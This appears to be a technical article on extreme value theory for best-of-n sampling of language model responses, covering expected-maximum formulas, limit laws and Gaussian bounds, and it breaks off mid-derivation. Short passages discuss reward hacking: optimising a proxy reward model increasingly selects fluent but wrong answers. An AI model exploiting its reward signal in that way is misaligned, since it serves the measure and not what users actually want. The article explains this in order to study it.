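# Extreme value theory of the maximum reward under best-of-n sampling

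## Best-of-n sampling and the distribution of scores

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's responses without further training. The model responds to a prompt n times, a separate program scores each response, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Most questions about the method reduce to how large the largest of n random numbers is likely to be, which is the subject of extreme value theory, a branch of probability. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels, and much the same mathematics applies to scores.

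A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers use the term "base policy" for the model before any selection takes place. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is a whole response.) A reward model scores the responses. It is usually also a language model, with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number.

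### The procedure

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-n sampling as follows. Given a prompt x, the method draws n responses independently from the base policy. It then scores each response y with the reward model r and returns the one with the highest r(x, y).

Suppose n is 4 and the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A, which correctly says in one sentence that air scatters blue light more than red, scores 0.6. Response B, which says that the sky reflects the ocean, scores −0.8. Response C, a long and fluent account of scattering with a mistake about ozone, scores 1.9. Response D, the single word "scattering", scores 0.3. Best-of-4 returns C and discards the rest. Four more draws could only raise the highest score or leave it at 1.9.

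Adding 5 to every score would not change which response is selected, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. The gaps between scores are still meaningful. People rarely grade responses; they compare two and say which they like better, and researchers fit the reward model to those comparisons. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) scaled the scores so that the difference between two responses' scores is the logit (the log of the odds) of the probability that a human labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. On that scale, the gap of 1.3 between C and A corresponds to a predicted probability of about 79% that a labeler prefers C.

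### Proxy, true and gold reward

They might be wrong to choose it, given the ozone mistake, and the reward model might also be wrong about what they would choose. The literature therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score the reward model gives and selection maximizes, from the true reward, which is the quality one actually wants, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. In a post on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, OpenAI explains that a reward model is far cheaper than having a person carefully check whether an answer is helpful or accurate. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the result of selecting by proxy reward with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

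Studying the gap between proxy and true reward requires the true reward for many responses, and human labels at that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of those labels to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then select the response with the highest proxy score and find its gold score at almost no cost, for n as high as 60,000. This setup is less realistic than using human labels. The gold model makes its own errors, and a proxy with the same architecture may well share some of them, so the gap between proxy and gold scores may not match the gap between proxy scores and human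 judgments.

Sometimes the proxy is much closer to the target. When the task is to make code run faster, a program can time each attempt, and the measured time is more or less what one cares about.

### Where the method comes from and who uses it

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, introduced best-of-n as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew between 8 and 512 summaries from a model and kept the one with the highest score, which they described as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They included some of these winning summaries in the comparisons used to train their next reward models.

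WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser, followed a year later. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, labelers preferred its answers to the ordinary ones only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts helped partly because each one could visit different websites. Best-of-64 sampling takes 64 times as much computation per answer. In mathematics, the usual starting point is the work of Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 used a learned verifier to rank many solutions to a problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats their work as the standard form of the method.

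By 2025 best-of-n had reached commercial products and published benchmark results. OpenAI added it to its coding assistant, Codex, in June, though the user chooses among the outputs and no reward model is involved (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*). Anthropic gave two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of 500 software bugs. According to R&D World, the model fixed 77.2% of them with one attempt each, and 82% when it made several attempts in parallel, a filter removed patches that broke existing tests, and an internal scoring model picked from the rest. Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had 113 reward models each pick from the same 16 responses per prompt, and a model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

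In best-of-n sampling, a single response may now be a long agent run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks, gave each agent 12 hours, and kept the best verified result. The first 50 agents delivered between 81% and 100% of the gain from all 100. When each draw takes 12 hours of computing, it matters a good deal whether another 50 would improve the result enough to justify running them.

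### One prompt, one distribution

For a fixed prompt, base policy and reward model, the n responses are independent draws from the same distribution, because the policy generates each one from the prompt alone, without its earlier attempts as input. The reward model applies the same function to each response, so the n scores are also independent draws from a single distribution, the score distribution for that prompt.

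The assumptions that scores are independent and identically distributed can both fail. Agents that share notes as they work do not produce independent scores, so Wang and colleagues, who also ran teams of ten agents with a common forum, counted each team as one draw. Scores pooled from different prompts are not identically distributed. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that a reward model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a 1.9 on one prompt may not be comparable to a 1.9 on another. Each prompt has its own distribution, and the mathematics applies to one prompt at a time.

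Four quantities describe a score distribution well enough for what follows.

- The cumulative distribution function F(t) is the probability that a random response scores t or less.
- The quantile function Q(u) runs the other way. It takes a fraction u between 0 and 1 and returns the score that a fraction u of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median score.
- The standard deviation σ measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
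- The upper tail, 1 − F(t), is the probability that a response scores above t, for high values of t.

For a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and σ = 1, F(1.645) = 0.95, so Q(0.95) = 1.645. The upper tail is about 2.3% at t = 2, 0.13% at t = 3 and 0.003% at t = 4. Real score distributions need not be Gaussian, and two with the same mean and σ can have very different upper tails.

### The highest of n scores

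Call the highest score M. It is at most t exactly when all n scores are at most t. Each of them is, with probability F(t), and because the draws are independent the probabilities multiply:

P(M ≤ t) = F(t)^n

In best-of-4 sampling, all four responses score at or below the 90th percentile with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the method returns a response from the top tenth only about a third of the time. With 64 draws, the chance of missing the top tenth is about one in 850.

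It helps to forget the scores for a moment and ask where the winner ranks among all the responses the base policy could have given. Let u = F(M) be the winner's percentile, written as a fraction. If F is continuous, so that ties practically never happen, the percentile of a single random response is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is the largest of n such numbers, and its cumulative distribution function is u^n. Differentiating gives its density:

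n · u^(n−1)

In the density n·u^(n−1), the factor n appears because any of the n draws may be the highest, and the power appears because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below u. This is the density of the Beta(n, 1) distribution, which has median 2^(−1/n) and mean n/(n + 1). It is a special case of a result for every rank, which Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) use in *OrderGrad* to train models on goals such as the best of k attempts.

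| n | Median percentile of the winner | Mean percentile | Range that holds 90% of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 to 95 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 47.3 to 98.7 |
| 16 | 95.8 | 94.1 | 82.9 to 99.7 |
| 64 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.4 to 99.92 |
| 1,000 | 99.93 | 99.90 | 99.70 to 99.995 |

At n = 64, the median winner is near the 98.9th percentile of the base policy's scores. The winner's mean percentile, written as a fraction, is the probability that the winner beats one new response from the base policy.

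The density also gives the change in each response's probability under selection. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, for continuous F, best-of-n makes a response at percentile u exactly n · u^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the base policy. With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely. The probability is unchanged near the 63rd percentile.

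For continuous scores, the distribution of the winner's percentile depends only on n, so the table applies to any reward model, language model or prompt. The score distribution matters only when converting the percentile to a score through M = Q(u), but there it makes a large difference. Among distributions with mean 0 and σ = 1, the score at that 98.9th percentile is 1.69 for a flat distribution, in which every score between two limits is equally likely, and 2.30 for a Gaussian. It is 3.53 for an exponential distribution, whose upper tail falls off more slowly.

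### KL divergence

One more quantity is needed, a measure of how far selection has moved the output away from the base policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p is the base policy and q the distribution of responses after selection, then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over responses y drawn from q, of log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q concentrates on responses that were rare under p. Beirami and colleagues explain that people want to keep it small because a policy close to the original should keep most of the original's abilities. OpenAI's post uses it to measure how much optimization has taken place.

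The simplest case is to sample until a response scores in the top eighth, then return it. Every response in the top eighth becomes 8 times as likely as before, and the rest never appear. The ratio q(y)/p(y) of new to original probability is 8 for every response that can occur, so the average of its logarithm, the KL divergence KL(q‖p), is log 8, or about 2.08 nats. Keeping the top half would give log 2, or about 0.69 nats. In general, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the fraction kept.

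Best-of-8 sampling is less selective than sampling only from the top eighth of the score distribution. About 34% of the time, all eight draws fall below the top eighth, so the winner comes from lower down. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is therefore smaller, around 1.2 nats by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

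## The expected maximum and the part played by the upper tail

The winner's percentile u has density n·u^(n−1) whatever the reward model, and the winner's score is Q(u). The expected maximum, meaning the average highest score over many repetitions of best-of-n on one prompt, is therefore the average of Q(u) under that density:

E[M] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The formula is exact for every n. At n = 1, the weight n·u^(n−1) equals 1 for all u, so the integral is the mean score. At n = 64, the top 5% of responses carry 96% of the weight, and the lower half carries about 5 parts in 10^20. Two reward models could therefore disagree about most responses below the 95th percentile and still have nearly the same expected maximum at n = 64, but usually not if they disagree about the top 5%.

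### What one more draw adds

Suppose n scores are already in hand and one more arrives. Fix a threshold t. The new score lifts the maximum from below t to above t only if the first n scores all fall at or below t and the new one lands above it, which happens with probability F(t)^n · (1 − F(t)). The rise in the maximum is the length of the stretch of thresholds it crosses, so integrating this probability over all t gives the expected rise:

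(E[M] for n + 1 draws) − (E[M] for n draws) = ∫ F(t)^n · (1 − F(t)) dt

The gain from one more sample is positive unless every response gets the same score. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the integrand by F(t), which is at most 1, so each gain is smaller than the one before. This holds for any score distribution with a finite mean, including heavy-tailed ones.

Papadatos (2016), in *On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges*, identifies exactly which curves an expected maximum can follow as n grows. The curve can be the square root of n, log n or the square root of log n. It can't be the square of log n, because the gain from each additional sample can't increase, and that curve's second gain (0.73) exceeds its first (0.48). If the measured mean of the highest proxy score rises faster as n grows, the likely causes are noise or a change in how the later responses were generated.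 Papadatos also cites Hoeffding's 1953 result that the full sequence of expected maxima determines the score distribution.

The expected gain from one more draw is the probability that the new draw is the highest of the n + 1, times the average margin by which it beats the old maximum when it is the highest. By symmetry, the probability is 1/(n + 1) for every continuous distribution, so the upper tail affects the gain only through the margin. For the 65th draw, the average margin is 0.05σ if the scores are uniform (flat between two limits), 0.38σ if they are Gaussian and exactly 1σ if they are exponential. For a Pareto distribution, whose upper tail is an exact power law, it is 2.1σ when the tail index α is 3.

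### Distributions with exact answers

For a few distributions the integral has a closed form.

If rewards are uniform on 0 to 1, then Q(u) = u, and the expected maximum is the integral of n·u^n from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). This is 1/(n + 1) below the highest possible reward, 1, so doubling n roughly halves the gap.

**Exponential with mean 1.** The upper tail is e^(−t). Given that an exponential score exceeds some threshold, the average excess over the threshold is 1, however high the threshold. The winning margin is therefore always 1 and the gain from draw n + 1 is 1/(n + 1). Adding up the gains gives the harmonic number

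E[M] = H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is close to log n + 0.577 for large n. The constant 0.577 is Euler's constant, usually written γ. The gains shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit.

Papadatos notes that the expected maximum of n standard logistic scores is H_n − 1/n. The logistic distribution closely resembles a Gaussian in the middle but has an exponential upper tail.

The standard Gumbel distribution has F(t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Raising this to the power n gives exp(−n·e^(−t)), which is F(t − log n). The maximum of n Gumbel scores therefore has the same distribution as one Gumbel score shifted up by log n, and its mean is log n + γ.

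**Pareto.** Take scores above 1 with upper tail t^(−α). Then Q(u) = (1 − u)^(−1/α), and for α > 1 the integral is a standard one:

E[M] = Γ(n + 1) · Γ(1 − 1/α) / Γ(n + 1 − 1/α)

For large n, the ratio is close to Γ(1 − 1/α) · n^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. With α = 3, it therefore takes about eight times as many draws to double the expected maximum.

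The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws has no closed form for general n, but it is easy to compute by numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to n = 200. The table below gives the expected maximum in standard deviations above the mean so that the distributions can be compared.

| n | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential | Pareto, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
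| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.74 | 4.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

The ranking at n = 2 is the reverse of the ranking at n = 64. Much of a Pareto distribution's σ comes from rare, very high scores, which seldom appear in two draws but become more likely as n grows. A typical response scores close to the mean, so a second draw improves little on the first. A comparison of two reward models at n = 2 or 4 is therefore a poor guide to which will have the higher maximum at n = 64, measured in its own standard deviations.

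### Bounds that assume no tail shape

How large could the expected maximum be if one knew only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores? The exact formula rearranges to

E[M] − μ = ∫₀¹ (Q(u) − μ) · (n·u^(n−1) − 1) du

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The first factor's is σ. The second's is the square root of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which simplifies, so that

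E[M] ≤ μ + σ · (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

*Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David, 1954) and *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* (Gumbel, 1954) give an upper bound on how far the expected maximum of n independent scores can exceed their mean, for any distribution with standard deviation σ. At n = 64 the bound is 5.59σ, while the actual value for Gaussian scores is 2.34σ. The bound grows like the square root of n/2, so at n = 1,000 it is 22.3σ, while the Gaussian value is only 3.24σ.

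A different distribution attains the bound at each n. Its score at percentile u must exceed the mean by an amount proportional to n·u^(n−1) − 1. For n = 64, about 94% of responses score slightly below the mean, by no more than 0.18σ, and the scores of the rest rise steeply to a ceiling 11.3σ above it. Because of this ceiling, the distribution's expected maximum soon flattens out as n grows beyond 64. The bound is more useful for checking reported numbers than for forecasting. If best-of-64 appears to raise the mean score by 7σ, either σ is wrong or a few lucky draws have distorted the average.

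The bound is lower for symmetric distributions. Gumbel credits Moriguti with showing that it is half of an earlier bound of Plackett's on the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores, so it is 4.0σ at n = 64. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) traces this work back to Plackett in 1947 and extends it to dependent scores. Dependence could matter for agents that share notes. In the most favorable case, the n scores would cover the distribution so evenly that one always came from the top 1/n. The weight in the integral is then n on that top slice and zero elsewhere, and the same argument gives √(n − 1) standard deviations, or 7.9 at n = 64. Real dependence mostly lowers the expected maximum, because similar responses cover less of the distribution.

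If the score distribution has a finite mean, the expected maximum grows more slowly than n, even if σ is infinite. Dividing the exact formula by n leaves the integral of Q(u)·u^(n−1), and u^(n−1) shrinks to zero for every u below 1, so E[M]/n tends to zero. Correa, Mallmann-Trenn and Romero (2025), in *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics*, add that no stronger general bound is possible, since some distributions come as close to growth in proportion to n as one likes. The fastest possible growth of the expected second-highest score is slower by a factor of roughly log n · log log n. In their simulations, the ratio of the highest score to the second-highest grew quickly with n on average, but this growth came from 1% of trials, and in the other 99% the ratio stayed about constant. With tails this heavy, the expected maximum is a poor guide to what a single user would see.

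If the mean itself is infinite because of the upper tail, the expected maximum is infinite for every n.

### Estimating the expected maximum from a pool

In practice Q is unknown, so the expected maximum for n up to N has to be estimated from a pool of N scored responses to a prompt. In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues average the maximum reward over every possible subset of size n from the pool. Running best-of-n many times and averaging the results would use up n responses per run, without reusing them for any other n.

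Even a modest pool has far too many subsets to enumerate: 64 responses contain about 490 trillion subsets of size 16. Sorting removes the problem. Rank the responses from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). The response of rank i wins a subset exactly when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, out of C(N, n) altogether. So the estimate is a weighted sum of the sorted scores, in which rank i has weight

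C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

These weights are a discrete version of the factor n·u^(n−1). They add up to 1 because each subset has exactly one winner. OpenAI points out in its post on Goodhart's law that this proves the hockey-stick identity.

The four answers about the blue sky scored −0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.9. Suppose a fifth answer, made up of two correct sentences, scores 1.1, and a careful person has also given each of the five answers a true reward.

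| Rank | Proxy score | True reward | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For n = 2, the estimated expected maximum is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 1.9 = 1.24. The estimates for n = 1 to 5 are 0.62, 1.24, 1.53, 1.74 and 1.90, so each additional sample adds less than the one before, as it must.

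The same weights also estimate the winner's true reward if we keep the ranking by proxy score but average the true rewards. With these invented numbers, the estimates are 0.46, 0.88, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.50. True reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls because the fluent answer with the ozone mistake wins more often as n grows. The proof that gains are positive and shrinking applies only to the quantity that selection maximizes, which here is the proxy score.

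Nakano and colleagues used the estimator in this second way, replacing true reward with a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the data. Its predictions matched human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected it to be too optimistic at large enough n, where the selected answers would exploit the validation model's errors too.

The estimator is unbiased because each subset of n responses from the pool is itself a valid best-of-n sample. Resampling the pool with replacement is biased. For n = 5 in the example, it gives 1.60 instead of 1.90, since some of the five draws repeat a response. The unbiased estimate can still be noisy, because the top-ranked response has weight n/N. At n = N/2 a single score has half the weight, and at n = N the estimate is just the pool's highest score.

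### The characteristic largest value

The exact formula requires all of Q, but a rough answer needs one point of it. Among n scores, the expected number above a threshold t is n·(1 − F(t)). If t is low, many scores exceed it and the maximum is almost certainly higher. If t is so high that the expected number is 0.01, the maximum is almost certainly lower. The maximum should therefore sit near the threshold b at which the expected number is 1:

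n · (1 − F(b)) = 1

This b is the characteristic largest value, the score that one response in n exceeds on average. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) calculate it for several distributions in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*. It is 1 − 1/n for uniform scores on 0 to 1 and log n for exponential scores. For Gaussian scores it grows roughly like the square root of 2 log n, and for the Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1, it is about n/π. Because b depends only on where the upper tail probability falls to 1/n, the middle of the distribution has no effect on how fast the maximum grows.

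The chance that all n scores stay at or below b is (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e, about 37%, as n grows. So b is a little below the typical maximum. For 64 Gaussian scores, b is 2.15σ above the mean score, the median of the maximum is 2.30σ above it, and the mean of the maximum is 2.34σ above it.

There is also a simple upper bound on the mean. The maximum cannot exceed a threshold t by more than the total of all the scores' excesses over t, so

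E[M] ≤ t + n · ∫ (1 − F(s)) ds, with the integral running from t upwards

The bound is tightest where its derivative with respect to t, 1 − n·(1 − F(t)), is zero, which happens at t = b. There it equals b + c, where c is the mean excess, the average amount by which scores above b exceed b. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) applies the argument to Pareto tails and gets α/(α − 1) · n^(1/α). For α = 3 and n = 64, this bound is 6, while the exact expected maximum is 5.43. The derivation does not assume independence, so the bound also holds for agents that share notes, provided each one's score still has distribution F.

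How close M stays to b as n grows depends on the tail. For unbounded scores, *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) gives the condition under which the distance between the maximum and some fixed sequence of thresholds goes to zero. The condition is that the ratio (1 − F(t + y)) / (1 − F(t)) goes to zero as t grows, for every positive y. Gaussian scores meet it. For exponential scores the ratio is e^(−y) at every t, so M keeps fluctuating around log n by about the same amount however large n gets. The ratio M/b still tends to 1 for exponential scores, by a theorem of Barndorff-Nielsen that *A Simple Point Estimator of the Power of Moments* (2017) quotes. For Pareto scores M/b does not tend to 1, and two runs of best-of-n with the same huge n can easily have maxima that differ by a factor of two.

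### Three limit laws

To describe the fluctuations, start with the fraction of all possible responses that would have beaten the winner, 1 − F(M), and multiply it by n. Call the result W. It exceeds s when F(M) < 1 − s/n, which has probability (1 − s/n)^n, and this tends to e^(−s). For large n, then, W is an exponential random variable with mean 1, whatever the score distribution, as long as F is continuous. (*Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) states the same fact in terms of −log W.) Solving for the maximum gives

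M = Q(1 − W/n)

The score distribution enters only through the shape of Q near 1, and three shapes cover nearly all the usual cases.

If the tail is exponential, Q(1 − p) = −log p, so M = log n − log W. Here −log W is at most z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), so it follows a Gumbel distribution. If the tail is t^(−α), then M = n^(1/α) · W^(−1/α), and W^(−1/α) follows a Fréchet distribution. If the scores have a ceiling and 1 − F(t) shrinks in proportion to the α-th power of the distance from t to the ceiling, the maximum falls short of the ceiling by an amount proportional to (W/n)^(1/α), and this shortfall follows a Weibull distribution.

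Fisher and Tippett found in 1928 that these are the only possibilities, and Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem runs as follows. Suppose that for some sequence of locations and positive scales, the rescaled maximum

(M − location) / scale

has a limiting distribution as n grows, and that the limit is not a single fixed number. Then, up to a shift and a change of units, the limit is Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Pruszczyk and Schehr compare the theorem with the central limit theorem, which does a similar job for averages. The table uses the b and c defined above for each n, and x* for the ceiling.

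| Limit law | Probability of a rescaled maximum ≤ z | Location | Scale | Mean of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | b | c | 0.577 |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−α)), z > 0 | 0 | b | Γ(1 − 1/α), if α > 1 |
| Weibull | exp(−(−z)^α), z < 0 | x* | x* − b | −Γ(1 + 1/α) |

*Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) lists constants of this form. Any other sequence works equally well if its difference from them becomes negligible compared with the scale.

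The set of score distributions that lead to a given law is that law's domain of attraction. The Fréchet domain consists of power-law tails, possibly multiplied by slowly varying factors such as logarithms. The Gumbel domain is much more varied. It contains the Gaussian and the exponential, but also the heavy-tailed lognormal and even some distributions with a finite upper limit. *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) explains that the criterion is whether the density falls off faster than any power as it nears its upper end, which may be finite or infinite. Knowing that scores belong to the Gumbel domain therefore doesn't settle how fast their maximum grows, which depends on b.

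The theorem also does not guarantee that a limit exists. If a reward model gives whole-number scores with no upper bound and an exponential-like tail, the maximum jumps between neighboring integers, and no rescaling smooths out the jumps.

### When the mean converges as well

A limiting distribution for M does not automatically give a limit for E[M], because rare, very large maxima can add to the mean while hardly affecting the distribution. Pickands (1968), in *Moment Convergence of Sample Extremes*, settled the matter for all three domains of attraction. The mean of the rescaled maximum converges to the mean of the limit law, provided it is finite for large enough n. For practical purposes, then,

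E[M] ≈ location + scale × mean of the limit law

The condition is mild. It rules out a Cauchy upper tail, for which the limit law exists but every expected maximum is infinite, but it allows a lower tail so heavy that a single score has no finite mean. If the chance of scoring below −t falls only like t^(−1/2), the chance that the best of three does so falls like t^(−3/2), which is fast enough. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) checks the condition for Gaussian scores in one line. The square of the maximum is at most the sum of the n squared scores, so its mean is at most n, and the mean of |M| is at most √n.

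Here is the approximation at n = 64, with b and c computed exactly.

| Scores | b | Approximate E[M] | Exact E[M] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.9844 | 0.9844 | 0.9846 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2.154 | 2.360 | 2.344 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.159 | 4.736 | 4.744 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.000 | 5.416 | 5.426 |

Pickands's theorem doesn't give the size of the error at a particular n. *Extreme bandits*, a paper by Carpentier and Valko on finding the source of the most extreme values, gives an explicit error bound for tails close to C·t^(−α), where the expected maximum is approximately (nC)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α). The bound requires an assumption about how quickly the tail approaches the pure power law, because convergence can otherwise be arbitrarily slow.

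All four approximations are accurate to within 1%, but the Gaussian one has the largest error relative to the scale of the fluctuations, about 4% of c. Pruszczyk and Schehr also remark that finite-n corrections are unusually large for the Gaussian.

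## Gaussian scores and the square root of log n

Researchers who need a formula for the winning score usually assume that the scores for a prompt are Gaussian, or a mixture of a few Gaussians. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this assumption to estimate when further samples start to favor wrong answers. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses it to compare best-of-n with other ways of steering a model while it answers. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. This approximation has the right growth rate for very large n, but at n = 64 it overstates the gap between the expected maximum and the mean by 23%.

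A Gaussian score with mean μ and standard deviation σ equals μ + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum of n scores is therefore μ plus σ times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussians, which is about 2.34 for n = 64. The four answers about the blue sky had a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. If all of the model's answers followed a Gaussian with those values, best-of-64 would score 0.5 + 2.34 = 2.84 on average. With σ = 2, it would score 5.19 on average.

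### The leading law from the tail

Write Φ(t) for the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function and φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) for its density. The upper tail 1 − Φ(t) is the integral of φ(s) from t upwards. It has no closed form, but for s above t the ratio s/t exceeds 1, so inserting that ratio makes the integral larger:

1 − Φ(t) < ∫ (s/t) · φ(s) ds = φ(t)/t

The last step is exact because the derivative of −φ(s) is s·φ(s). The tail also has a lower bound, φ(t) · t/(t² + 1), and *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) uses both bounds. At t = 3 the bounds are 0.00133 and 0.00148, and the true value is 0.00135. The ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as t grows.

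Now put φ(b)/b in place of the tail in the rule n · (1 − Φ(b)) = 1, which defines the characteristic largest value b. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

b² ≈ 2 log n − 2 log b − log 2π

For large n the last two terms are small next to 2 log n, so b ≈ √(2 log n). The square root comes from the square in e^(−t²/2), because doubling a threshold roughly quadruples the log-odds against a score exceeding it. For an exponential tail, doubling the threshold only doubles the log-odds, and the maximum grows like log n.

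Gasull and colleagues also prove bounds on b for every n from 2 upwards:

2 log n − log(4π log n) < b² < 2 log n

At n = 64 the lower and upper bounds on b are 2.09 and 2.88, and its true value is 2.15. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower slowly tends to 1, so b/√(2 log n) also tends to 1. Since the expected maximum exceeds b by at most the mean excess c, which shrinks as n grows, E[M]/√(2 log n) has the same limit.

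### An upper bound that allows correlated draws

A short argument shows that σ√(2 log n) is also a ceiling on the expected maximum at every n. Take scores X₁ to Xₙ with mean 0 and pick any positive number s. Then

e^(s·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)] ≤ E[e^(sX₁)] + … + E[e^(sXₙ)] = n · e^(s²σ²/2)

The first inequality is Jensen's: the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second holds because e^(sM) is one of the n terms in the sum, and the others are positive. The final equality uses the moment generating function of a Gaussian, meaning the average of e^(sX) as a function of s. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

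E[M] ≤ (log n)/s + sσ²/2

As s grows, (log n)/s falls and sσ²/2 rises. Their sum is smallest at s = √(2 log n)/σ, where the bound becomes σ√(2 log n).

As Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, the scores need not be independent, because no step of the proof multiplies probabilities. The scores need not be Gaussian either, since the same bound holds for any scores whose moment generating function never exceeds e^(s²σ²/2), a class called sub-Gaussian.

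For independent Gaussian scores there is a matching lower bound. Zhou, Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families*, take it from Kamath:

E[M] ≥ σ · √(log n) / √(π log 2)

At n = 2, the lower bound equals the exact expected maximum, σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. The upper bound is 2.09 times the lower bound at every n, so together they determine the growth rate to within a factor of about two, even when n is small.

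The lower bound does need independence. If all n responses are identical, the expected maximum is the mean score. Now suppose every pair of scores has correlation ρ because all n share a random component, such as a plan that agents agreed on before splitting up. The shared component shifts every score equally and has mean zero, so the expected gain over the mean comes only from the individual components, which have standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent scores. With ρ = 0.5 and n = 64, it falls from 2.34σ to 1.66σ, slightly less than the gain from 13 independent draws.

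Zhou and colleagues, who study how to pick a few good options from a large set, give a small example of why correlation matters. In two equally likely situations, option A yields 1 and 0, option B yields 0.9 and 0.1, and option C yields −0.1 and 1. A and B have the highest averages, 0.5 each against 0.45 for C. But choosing the better option in each situation yields an average of only 0.55 from A and B, compared with 1 from A and C.

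Dependence between scores can also raise the expected maximum, but only slightly for Gaussian scores. In the most favorable case, one score always comes from the top 1/n of the distribution, and the expected maximum is b + c. For 64 Gaussian scores that is 2.51σ, compared with 2.34σ for independent ones. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) quote a 1976 formula of Lai and Robbins for this case in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*. The gain over independent draws is about 0.42σ/√(2 log n), which vanishes as n grows.

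### The refined law

The leading law discarded −2 log b and −log 2π. To restore them, put √(2 log n) in place of b inside the small term, which turns 2 log b into log(2 log n):

b² ≈ 2 log n − log log n − log 4π

For A much larger than B, √(A − B) is close to √A − B/(2√A). Applying this gives the refined location:

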